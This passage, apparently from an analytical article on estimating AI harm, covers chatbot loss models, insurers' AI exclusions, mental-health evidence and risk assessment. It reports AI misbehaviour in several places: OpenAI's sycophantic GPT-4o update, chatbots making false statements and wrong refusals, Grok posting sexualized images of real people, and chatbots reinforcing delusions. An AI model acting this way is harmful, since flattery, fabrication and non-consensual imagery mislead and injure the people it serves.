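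The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because the system prompt was shared, one change could quickly improve replies for everybody, whereas a company that finds the same bad habit in 1,000 human advisers has to retrain them one by one.

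The damage from such a fault depends on how long it lasts and how many conversations it spoils, so detecting it twice as fast roughly halves the number of spoiled conversations. OpenAI's accounts include no estimate of how many people received sycophantic replies or were harmed. The company promised tests for sycophancy and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. The new tests should catch this fault if it recurs, while letting such concerns block a launch matters more for faults that nobody yet knows how to measure.

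### A loss model for one organization

A company that deploys a chatbot can estimate its expected loss as

expected loss = N × p × (1 − c) × a × s,

where N is the number of conversations, p the share with an error, c the share of errors that staff catch, a the share of uncaught errors that lead to a loss, and s the average cost to the company of each loss. Each share must describe the cases that remain after the previous step. If staff mainly catch expensive errors, for example, s should be the average cost of the cheaper ones that they miss.

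The insurer from the first section has 200,000 conversations a month and wrongly refuses cover in 0.4% of them. Of the 800 wrong refusals, 7.5% cost a customer €700. Suppose the insurer must reimburse these customers and has no other costs. Without staff checks, it would pay €42,000 a month.

Now suppose that 10% of conversations normally end in a refusal, rightly or wrongly, and the insurer's staff can review 1,000 refusals a day. They catch 90% of the errors they review. In an ordinary month the chatbot makes about 670 refusals a day, so staff can review them all. Then a faulty update makes it refuse half of all enquiries for five days, including 40% of all enquiries that it refuses wrongly. The staff now face 3,300 refusals a day and can review only 30% of them.

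| | Ordinary month | Five-day fault |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200,000 | 33,300 |
| Wrong refusals | 800 | 13,300 |
| Loss without staff checks | €42,000 | €700,000 |
| Share of errors that staff catch | 90% | 27% |
| Loss with staff checks | €4,200 | €511,000 |

The checks reduce the loss in both cases, but they work much better in ordinary months. Without them, the fault causes 17 times the loss of an ordinary month, and with them, about 120 times. A manager who looked only at ordinary months would overestimate how well the checks protect the company. Replacing the staff with a second chatbot would remove the capacity limit, but if it used the same model or outdated documents as the first, it might approve the same errors.

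If such a fault happens once every two years, it adds about €255,000 to the average yearly loss, compared with €50,000 from ordinary errors. Most of the expected loss therefore depends on how often faulty updates happen, which the insurer can't learn from a month of scored conversations.

| Input | Where the insurer could find it |
|---|---|
| Number of conversations | Usage logs |
| Error rate | Conversation scores, corrected for the judge's mistakes |
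| Share of errors that staff catch | Tests in which managers plant known errors |
| Share of uncaught errors that lead to a loss | Complaints and follow-up with customers |
| Cost of each loss | Contracts, court decisions and past payments |
| Frequency and length of shared faults | Records of past updates and of how quickly staff detected problems |

Contracts can change an organization's loss even when the conversations stay the same. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Other developers offer comparable terms, although several protect customers more fully against intellectual property claims. If the insurer had paid €60,000 for its model over the year, it could recover at most that amount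 under such a contract, even if the developer's update had caused the whole €511,000 loss.

An organization's losses also depend on whom the courts hold liable. After Air Canada's chatbot misled a passenger about a discount, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its website, as Rosanes recounts in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The loss was only CAD 812. A harm score for that conversation could show that the answer was wrong, but not that the airline would have to honour it.

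CSIS cites the Air Canada case and three others, with amounts of up to $1.5 billion, to show that one kind of failure can cause losses of very different sizes. But the four cases involve different kinds of failure. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used deepfakes, and the $1.5 billion was Anthropic's copyright settlement. Only the Air Canada case and a $110 million claim against Google concern false statements that a company's own AI made to the public. Those two amounts still differ by a factor of more than 100,000, but the $110 million is what the plaintiff demands, so it is weak evidence of what a false statement costs.

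### What happened to companies whose chatbots failed

Documented incidents show which costs a loss model can miss. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and collected 68 problematic conversations that could harm the company deploying the AI system. They required credible evidence and a public record of a significant part of the conversation, and excluded failures found only in research.

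Le Jeune and colleagues classified each incident by its most serious consequence for the deployer, and put damage to reputation at 87%, legal liability at 11% and financial loss at 2%. These shares can't serve as probabilities in a loss model, because the collection includes only incidents that became public, and almost any such incident brings bad publicity. A company that quietly refunded thousands of customers would not appear. They acknowledge this bias and warn against using the collection as a quantitative benchmark.

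About 69% of the incidents led to no operational change, 19% to a patch and 12% to a complete shutdown. The formula above leaves out the cost of a shutdown, which can exceed the cost of the errors. If the insurer turned off its chatbot for a month and answered 200,000 enquiries by telephone at €5 each, it would spend €1 million, nearly twice the loss from the five-day fault.

The cost of an error also depends on who sees it. In the largest financial case in the collection, Google's chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in a promotional video, which contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The same mistake in a private conversation would probably have cost Google nothing. A fall in share price does not belong in the same total as refunds, because the company does not pay it out and it may reverse.

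Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether ten moderation systems would have caught the failures. The commercial services detected only 10% to 50% of the unsafe conversations. False information was the most common problem, at about a third of incidents, and a filter without access to the facts cannot detect it. Generic filters also lack information about which promises a particular company allows its chatbot to make. General-purpose language models did better when they had a list of the relevant hazards. A low rate of hate speech doesn't show how often a chatbot invents discounts, so a deployer needs scores for the errors that cost it money.

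### Why bank regulators abandoned internal loss models

Banks spent years trying to solve a similar problem with *operational risk*, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. From 2004, the international rules known as Basel II let some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against this risk, an option called the Advanced Measurement Approach.

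A common method modelled frequency and severity separately. If K is the number of losses in a year and X the size of each, and sizes are independent of one another and of K, the total has

mean = E[K] × E[X],

variance = E[K] × Var(X) + Var(K) × E[X]².

Shared causes affect the total through the second term. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 costly errors on average, each costing €50 with a standard deviation of €100. The expected loss is €50,000. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about €3,500. With the correlation of 0.001 from the earlier example, that standard deviation rises to about €50,000, and the spread in the cost of individual errors adds almost nothing to it. The true standard deviation could be higher still, since a fault that causes more errors may also make each one more expensive.

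Banks fed these models their own loss records, other banks' losses, expert scenarios and warning indicators. IFLR's *PRIMER* notes that practice varied significantly among banks, as did their ability to measure the risk. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016) proposed removing the internal-model approach. The Committee, which sets international banking standards, found the approach too complex and different banks' results not comparable, which had eroded confidence in the capital figures that banks reported. Schwartz's *Basel Consults on Overhaul of Operational Risk Management* (2016) also quotes the concern that the existing methods had left "insufficient levels of capital for some banks".

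According to Euromoney's *What is operational risk and how was it addressed?*, banks have paid more than $400 billion in fines for misconduct since 2012. Such fines often follow a practice that a bank repeated with thousands of customers, much as a chatbot might give thousands of people the same wrong answer.

The rules required estimates that the data could not support. Capital had to cover losses in all but the worst year in 1,000, and no bank has a record that long. Suppose two banks agree on the loss to expect once in 20 years, but one fits a Pareto tail with α = 1.5 and the other α = 1.2. The first bank then estimates the once-in-1,000-years loss at about 14 times the once-in-20-years loss, and the second at about 26 times (50^(1/α)). The second bank needs nearly twice as much capital, though a short loss record may not show which α is right.

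Loss models still have uses. The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, cites studies in which different banks' models gave very comparable results at the 1-in-20-year level, and supports using them for stress tests. *Op risk managers say models will survive phase-out of AMA* reports that risk managers still saw good reasons to keep them, even though the EU's final rules were to end their use for setting capital requirements from January 2025. A company with an AI loss model could use it to plan for a bad year and compare safeguards. But the company has even less basis for a 1-in-1,000-year estimate than the banks had, because its records are shorter and each update to the AI model may change the process that produced them.

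The banks' replacement method is a single formula that combines figures from financial statements with a bank's past losses. It makes results easier to compare, but AI deployers can't simply copy it. Most have few recorded AI losses, and revenue is a poor measure of exposure when one company uses AI to correct spelling and another uses it to approve loans.

### Why insurers are excluding AI

An insurer normally manages uncertainty about each client by covering many of them. Suppose it insures 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a €1 million claim in a year, so the expected total is €10 million. If the claims are independent, €30 million will almost certainly be enough to pay them. If all the companies use the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the expected total is still €10 million, but there is a 1% chance of €1 billion in claims.

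In late 2025, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said of AI that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not a single fault that set off as many as 10,000 claims together, The Decoder reported. A policy limit caps what an insurer pays to one client, but not how many clients one fault affects. The number of claims is not a problem in itself, since 10,000 claims of $40,000 also come to $400 million.

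In November 2025, news outlets reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation alone could trigger it. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from general liability policies.

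CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its wording. By November, however, Lucas (2026) told insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies and that most clients had not checked their cover.

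CSIS reproduces a table of 14 AI risks against eight types of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations, or 80%, are marked as excluded. That share exaggerates the gap in insurance cover, because a company needs only one policy to cover each risk. If each risk were fully covered by exactly one type of policy, 98 of the 112 combinations, or 88%, would still be exclusions. The table's stronger evidence of a gap is that some risks have no cover under any policy.

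Existing policies may also cover more than insurers intended. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is under "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude it. They also describe a scenario, not a forecast, in which a severe event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. Their report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and critics quoted by Rosanes point to its commercial interest in such warnings.

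It is unclear how often one AI fault would harm thousands of companies. CSIS's examples, such as a widely used model that repeats the same medical error, are hypothetical, and the real precedent it cites, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, involved conventional software. The GPT-4o update reached a vast number of people, but OpenAI released it in ChatGPT and reversed it within days. Companies that run their chatbots on a fixed version of a model would not all receive such a change at once, but they would still share any fault already in that version.

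### Who still offers cover, and how they price it

Several insurers cover AI explicitly, usually with low limits or narrow conditions:

| Insurer | What it covers | Reported limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system performing worse than an agreed threshold | The client and insurer define the task and the threshold |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per client |
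| AIUC | Harm caused by AI agents | Up to $50 million per client |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over companies' use of generative AI | Medium-sized and large companies |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

Chubb covers some AI risks but, according to the Marketing AI Institute, excludes "widespread" incidents in which one model failure affects many clients. This protects Chubb from correlated claims, but a wrong answer costs a client the same whether or not other companies' chatbots also gave it.

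AIUC tests a client's system before setting a premium. Auditors try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the premium depends on how safe the agent proves to be (Fortune, 2025). The Edinburgh Futures Institute suggests another option, premiums that rise with each decision or model call. Such a premium would reflect the number of conversations, but it would also have to account for the chance that many of them fail together.

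Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. It estimates the probability and severity of underperformance, partly from the system's past results, and charges less for more reliable systems. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* adds that tests of generative models should cover one specified task and use a representative sample of inputs, and that the parties must define in advance what counts as a false or harmful answer. Conversation scores are directly useful for such insurance because the contract can specify how to score an answer and how many failures lead to a payment.

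A 2023 presentation published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describes this kind of cover as insuring errors above the expected number. If a policy pays s for every error above a threshold t, the average payout is

s × E[max(0, K − t)],

where K is the number of errors. Take a threshold of 1,200 errors a month and a payment of €50 for each one above it. For a service with an average of 1,000 independent errors, the average payout is practically zero, because 1,200 is more than six standard deviations above the mean. Service B has the same average, but in its one bad month out of 100 the insurer would pay €487,500, so the average payout is about €4,900 a month. Nearly all of a fair premium would therefore pay for the shared fault. An insurer that relied on ten years of past results without a bad month would set the premium far too low.

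Munich Re's terms reflect this difficulty by allowing the insurer to pause the policy, change the threshold or adjust the price if the underlying foundation model gets significantly worse or the insurer expects it to. These terms make the risk easier to insure, but a pause could leave the client without cover just when an update has made errors more likely.

The largest AI developers cannot buy enough insurance. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, while some of the claims against AI companies run to billions. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. Anthropic also discloses there that it has made uncapped promises to compensate others. CSIS proposes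 that the US government cover correlated AI losses above a set total, as it does for terrorism, but such a scheme would need a rule for deciding which claims came from the same AI failure.

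## From usage rates to harm in society

A company's loss model includes only what the company has to pay, while a claim about harm to society must cover everyone's losses. Flagged conversations are only part of the evidence for such a claim. Some users in distress would have been in distress without the chatbot, so the claim needs a comparison with what would have happened if they hadn't had one. It also needs evidence linking conversations to outcomes such as hospital admissions. Finally, it has to include people who never used the product, such as women whose photographs a stranger alters, or readers whose books grow more alike because writers rely on the same few models.

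Comparing users with non-users can miss such effects. For example, if half the members of a local support group switch to chatbots and the group closes, the other members lose it too.

### Attributable harm

Let R₁ be the rate of some outcome among N users, and R₀ the rate that the same people would have had without the chatbot. Then

attributable harm = N × (R₁ − R₀).

A negative result means the chatbot prevented more harm than it caused. For a whole society, an analyst has to repeat the calculation for non-users and add the result. R₀ is difficult to estimate because nobody can observe the same people with and without a chatbot at the same time, and people who choose not to use one may differ from users in other ways.

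If RR is the risk ratio R₁/R₀, the chatbot accounts for a share 1 − 1/RR of its users' cases. OpenAI reported signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of weekly users, which came to about 1.2 million people. The table shows how many of those cases ChatGPT would account for under different assumptions about its effect.

| Effect of ChatGPT on users' risk | In distress without it | In distress with it | Net effect |
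|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 20% | 1.5 million | 1.2 million | 300,000 fewer |
| None | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 0 |
| Raises it by 25% | 960,000 | 1.2 million | 240,000 more |

OpenAI would have reported the same 0.15% in all three cases, so the figure doesn't measure how much harm ChatGPT causes or prevents. Even a net effect of zero could mean either that ChatGPT affects nobody or that each week it pushes 100,000 people into distress and helps 100,000 others out of it.

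Population surveys give some idea of whether 0.15% is surprising. In recent US government surveys, about 5% of adults reported having seriously considered suicide in the past year. If they were in that state for w weeks of the year on average, and a share d of them revealed it to ChatGPT in each of those weeks, the weekly figure would be

5% × d × w/52.

This equals 0.15% if everyone reveals it and w is about 1.6 weeks, or if a quarter do and w is about 6 weeks. Both are believable, so the weekly figure could arise without any effect of ChatGPT. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT has users all over the world and OpenAI's category is narrower than serious thoughts of suicide. It also can't rule out an effect, because if ChatGPT had doubled the number of people in distress, a slightly different guess about d or w would still give 0.15%.

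Suicide deaths have a firmer base rate, about 720,000 a year worldwide, or roughly 9 per 100,000 people. At that rate, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would have about 105,000 suicides a year even if it had no effect on them, which is Altman's reasoning applied to a full year. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 1,000 deaths a year. No experiment could detect a change that small. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a 25% rise, a trial would need more than 3 million people in each group for a year. Researchers therefore measure more common outcomes, such as loneliness and depressive symptoms, or look for severe cases in existing records.

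### Psychiatric records and news reports

Danish psychiatrists searched the records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each. These terms appeared in 181 of more than 10 million notes, covering 126 patients. Two assessors judged that notes on 38 of the patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. Delusions were the main problem in 11 cases, suicidality or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for companionship or to learn about their illness.

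Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, but this is not a rate of harm. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so many users probably went unrecorded. But a patient who was already developing delusions might have built them around a chatbot only because it was there, and might have become just as ill without it. The researchers said the notes could not establish a cause.

Aarhus University's press release on the study, *New research*, went further. In it, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard says that chatbot use appears to contribute significantly to consolidating delusions, and that it is risky for people with severe mental illness. Advising these patients to be careful is reasonable because caution has few downsides for them, but the advice depends more on clinical judgment than on the 38 cases. The release also reports a clear increase over time in notes about potentially harmful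 use. ChatGPT launched during the study period and gained hundreds of millions of users, so such notes would have become more common even if the risk to each user had stayed the same.

News reports are a weaker source for rates because journalists look for severe cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. These cases are enough to justify investigating how a chatbot could contribute. Trends in such reports are also hard to interpret. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) writes that reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but an editor of the database that collects them told him that closer media attention explains part of the rise.

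### Trials and long-term studies

Random assignment lets researchers estimate R₀, because the groups differ only by chance before the trial begins. Some trials have found benefits. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, which is mostly critical of AI therapy, cites a 2025 trial at Dartmouth in which the therapy chatbot Therabot reduced depressive symptoms compared with a waiting list. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compared a chatbot built for a short form of talking therapy with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment. After three weeks, both chatbot groups had significantly fewer depressive symptoms than the untreated group.

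These results are good evidence that a chatbot can help some people who would otherwise get nothing. They don't show that it is as good as a therapist, or that it never does serious harm. If a chatbot triggered a crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have a 90% chance of recording no crises.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) randomly assigned people to versions of a model that either sought or avoided a personal relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points, but the benefit shrank with repeated use. After a month, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10).

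This is reassuring about the average user over one month. But everyone in the comparison used a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how either version compares with no chatbot. An average can also hide rare harm. If one user in 1,000 got worse by two standard deviations, the average would fall by 0.002 standard deviations, far too little for this trial to detect.

The choice of control group determines what a trial measures. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or doing a solitary word task at a keyboard. This design separates the effect of the chatbot from the effect of typing by oneself. Estimating the effect on society requires comparing chatbot use with what people would have done without it, which for some would have been calling a friend and for others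 watching videos.

Studies that follow people over time often lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed social chatbot users twice. Among those still using chatbots at the second survey, heavier use in the first had no clear direct association with later well-being (−0.02, 95% interval −0.13 to 0.09). The indirect association was small and negative (−0.06, −0.12 to −0.02), because early heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users in the second survey had lower well-being. But the second survey measured that use and well-being at the same time, so low well-being could equally have led people to use chatbots more. The results also exclude people who had stopped using chatbots, who may have fared differently.

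### What large surveys can add

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people, of whom 10.3% used generative AI daily. Daily users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression. To see how much this could matter, suppose that AI use caused the whole difference. If a share u of the population is exposed, the exposure accounts for this share of all cases:

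u(RR − 1) / [1 + u(RR − 1)].

With u at 10.3% and RR at 1.3, the result is 3%. This is somewhat too high, because a 30% rise in odds means a smaller rise in risk when an outcome is common. The true figure could be zero if depressed people use AI more but it doesn't affect their depression, or negative if they use it more and it helps them.

There is some evidence that mental health problems precede dependence on AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence. It also cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure is alarming, but it reflects what respondents remembered and how they understood it. It does not measure how many harmed themselves as a result, and a few careless or joking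 answers in every hundred would inflate it noticeably.

In November 2026, Gallup published an online survey, conducted with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so those who use AI as a companion must often have human friends too.

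Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. A teenager in an unsafe home, for example, might be both lonelier and more likely to confide in a chatbot. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that well-being in the same survey was more strongly linked to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. Asking the same teenagers again each year would show whether loneliness or AI use came first, though a change at home could still affect both.

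### Simulated conversations

Researchers can study dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen by having one model simulate a distressed user and another reply. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, began with 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They generated five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, which gave 2,160 scenarios. They ran every scenario with four models and used another model to classify the replies. It classified 53% as improving the user's situation, 10% as making no difference and 37% as making it worse.

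The 37% comes from simulated scenarios that do not represent a population of real users. Each of the six conditions supplies a sixth of the scenarios, although depression is vastly more common than homicide. The simulated users also deteriorate by design, since their messages follow the clinical stages of an illness. To turn the result into a rate for society, an analyst would have to know how often real users are in such situations, which the simulations do not measure. If one reply in 100 occurs in such a situation, 0.37% of all replies would make matters worse. If one in 10,000 does, the figure would be 0.0037%.

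The 2,160 scenarios also come from 18 cases, with 120 from each, so they are less varied than 2,160 independent scenarios would be. If scenarios from the same case had an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be about 13, and the full set would carry as much information as about 170 independent scenarios. The model that judged the replies saw a description of the scenario but not the earlier conversation, so it could have misread replies that depended on that conversation.

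Simulations are better evidence of how harm could develop. In *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Across 300 conversations of ten turns, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This makes a feedback loop plausible, and a developer could use the same set-up to check whether a new model resists it. Simulated users provide little evidence about how people think, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, and real people can also end the conversation.

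### Small risks spread over many people

The documented cases are mostly severe, but severe cases need not account for most of the harm. In the 1980s the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a small risk spread over many people can produce more cases than a large risk in a few. Here is an invented example with 100 million chatbot users:

| | Vulnerable users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
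| People | 1 million | 99 million |
| Added risk of depression in a year | 2% | 0.1% |
| Added cases | 20,000 | 99,000 |

The vulnerable users face 20 times the risk of other users but account for only 17% of the cases. A special service that prevented 90% of the harm to them would avert 18,000 cases. A change to the model that lowered everyone else's added risk by a quarter would avert almost 25,000, although each person's risk would fall by only 0.025 percentage points. Rose called this the *prevention paradox*, because a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person.

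If the vulnerable users' added risk were 20%, however, they would account for two thirds of all cases, and the special service would be the better choice. In general, the larger group produces more cases unless the ratio of the risks exceeds the ratio of the group sizes. In OpenAI's data, users not flagged for signs of suicidal planning outnumber flagged users by about 665 to 1. Unless flagged users are more than about 665 times as likely to attempt suicide in a given week, most attempts among ChatGPT users would involve people OpenAI had not flagged.

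Rose's argument also applies to trials that find no average effect, because a shift too small to detect could still harm many people. Suppose emotional health follows a bell curve and the 2.28% of people more than two standard deviations below the average need treatment. If everyone's score fell by 0.05 standard deviations, the largest decline that the month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots couldn't rule out, the share below that cutoff would rise to 2.56%. Among 100 million users, about 284,000 more people would need treatment. Nobody has shown that such a shift has happened.

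### Counting Grok's images

When an AI output is itself the harm, a sample of outputs can directly support an estimate of total harm to society. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. A woman whose picture Grok altered is violated as soon as the image appears, so researchers can count harmful images without tracking what anyone does later. Because the posts were public, outsiders could count and sample them.

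*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes an analysis by The New York Times, the authors' newspaper, and another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
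| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

Both used AI to classify the images, and the Times's reporters checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's count as 12,995 sexualized images. The sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images in the total, which is too small to explain a gap of 1.2 million. The different periods also explain little of the gap, since 65% of 4.4 million is still 2.9 million.

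Most of the gap must come from what each group counted and how its software classified it. The CCDH included men and children, and its definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) supports this explanation. It examined more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying these gives about 43%, close to the Times's 41%. Booth cites another estimate of 6,700 sexualized images an hour, which would total 1.4 million over nine days.

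The figure for children is less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualized images of likely children in its sample and extrapolated to 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. If the classification mistook one adult image in 1,000 for a sexualized image of a child, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. AI Forensics reported that 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but this included 18-year-olds and images that were not sexualized, so it doesn't conflict with the CCDH's figure.

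The 311,762 images Grok posted in the nine days before Musk drew attention to the feature provide a rough baseline. Even if all of them had been sexualized images of women, the Times's figure of 1.8 million would still be an increase of about 1.5 million. Some users might otherwise have turned to other tools, but Conger and colleagues report that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

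The totals don't show how many people were victims, because one person can appear in thousands of images. The CCDH also did not say how many images Grok made without consent, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. The totals leave out images that people generated privately, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that Grok's separate app reportedly continued to undress real people after X restricted the feature. Even with these limits, the conclusion that Grok published more than a million sexualized images of women in nine days is about as secure as any societal figure on AI harm.

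### Models that fill in the missing links

Most harms leave no public trail, so analysts have to estimate the steps between an AI system and its effects. Nuclear engineers do this with *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it:

P(harm) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

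*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to general-purpose AI. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, knowledge and possible actions, and look for ways that each could lead to harm. They trace the path from the system to society, estimate likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. Because there are few records of AI failures, assessors choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

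Broad bands reflect the uncertainty in each estimate, but that uncertainty grows with each step in the chain. If an assessor knows each of three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, their product could span a factor of 1,000. Even if the errors are independent and partly cancel out, the range is still a factor of about 50. The total can also be too low because assessors overlooked a pathway to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues note that an AI model, unlike a power grid, doesn't break down into parts with known failure rates, and that it can fail in new ways. Rismani and colleagues add that harm can emerge from interactions even when every component works as intended, so a list of component failures would not include it.

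A scenario model applies the same idea to one kind of harm and compares it with and without AI. Suppose 10,000 fraudsters each make 100 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim €2,000. The yearly loss is €20 million. A new chatbot then scores 80% on a benchmark of persuasive writing, and experts judge from this result that fraudsters using it would each make 200 attempts a year and succeed in 1.5% of them. The yearly loss would rise to €60 million, so the estimated harm from AI is €40 million a year.

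The benchmark score affects the result only through the experts' judgment that 1% becomes 1.5% and 100 becomes 200. If they had chosen 1.2% instead of 1.5%, the attributable loss would be €28 million. Writing the model down lets critics see which assumption matters and test it. For example, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to receive messages written with or without AI and compare the response rates.

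Expert surveys skip the chain and ask for the outcome. MIT FutureTech, a research group, had experts divide 100 points among five levels of severity for each of 24 AI risks, to show how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. One scenario assumed no further AI-specific mitigation and another assumed practical, cost-effective measures, so the difference between the answers shows how much harm the experts think such measures could prevent. Two of the ten categories of harm give an idea of the scale:

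| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No more than minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

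The top levels are too wide to determine the expected loss. Putting one point out of 100 on "catastrophic" adds $1 billion to the expected loss if a catastrophe means losing $100 billion, but $100 billion if it means losing $10 trillion. There is no separate level for a loss of $50 billion. Experts also had to use the highest level that applied to any type of harm, so a risk that causes one severe harm gets the same rating as one that causes five. The published chart shows average answers, which would look the same whether every expert split the points equally between "negligible" and "catastrophic" or half put all their points on one and half on the other. Publishing the spread of answers would distinguish these two cases.

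We can test the experts' forecasting before 2030 by asking them for the probabilities of many smaller events over the next few months. If they give 20% to each of 50 events, about ten should happen. This is a better test than waiting for the 2030 outcome, because a single outcome can't show whether a 5% forecast was good. An expert who passes could still be wrong about catastrophes, which differ from anything in the test, but there is less reason to trust the catastrophe forecasts of an expert who fails.

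Analysts can also test a causal model against an outcome it should predict. Suppose a model implies that chatbots cause delusions in one user in 10,000 each year. The Danish region has about 1.4 million inhabitants, so if half of them use chatbots, it should have about 70 such cases a year. The 11 patients with delusions in the records don't refute this, because clinicians weren't asking about chatbots. If for a year they asked every new patient with delusions about chatbot use and found only five heavy users, the model's rate would be far too high, unless most affected people never reached psychiatric care.

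## How AI companies and evaluators report risk now

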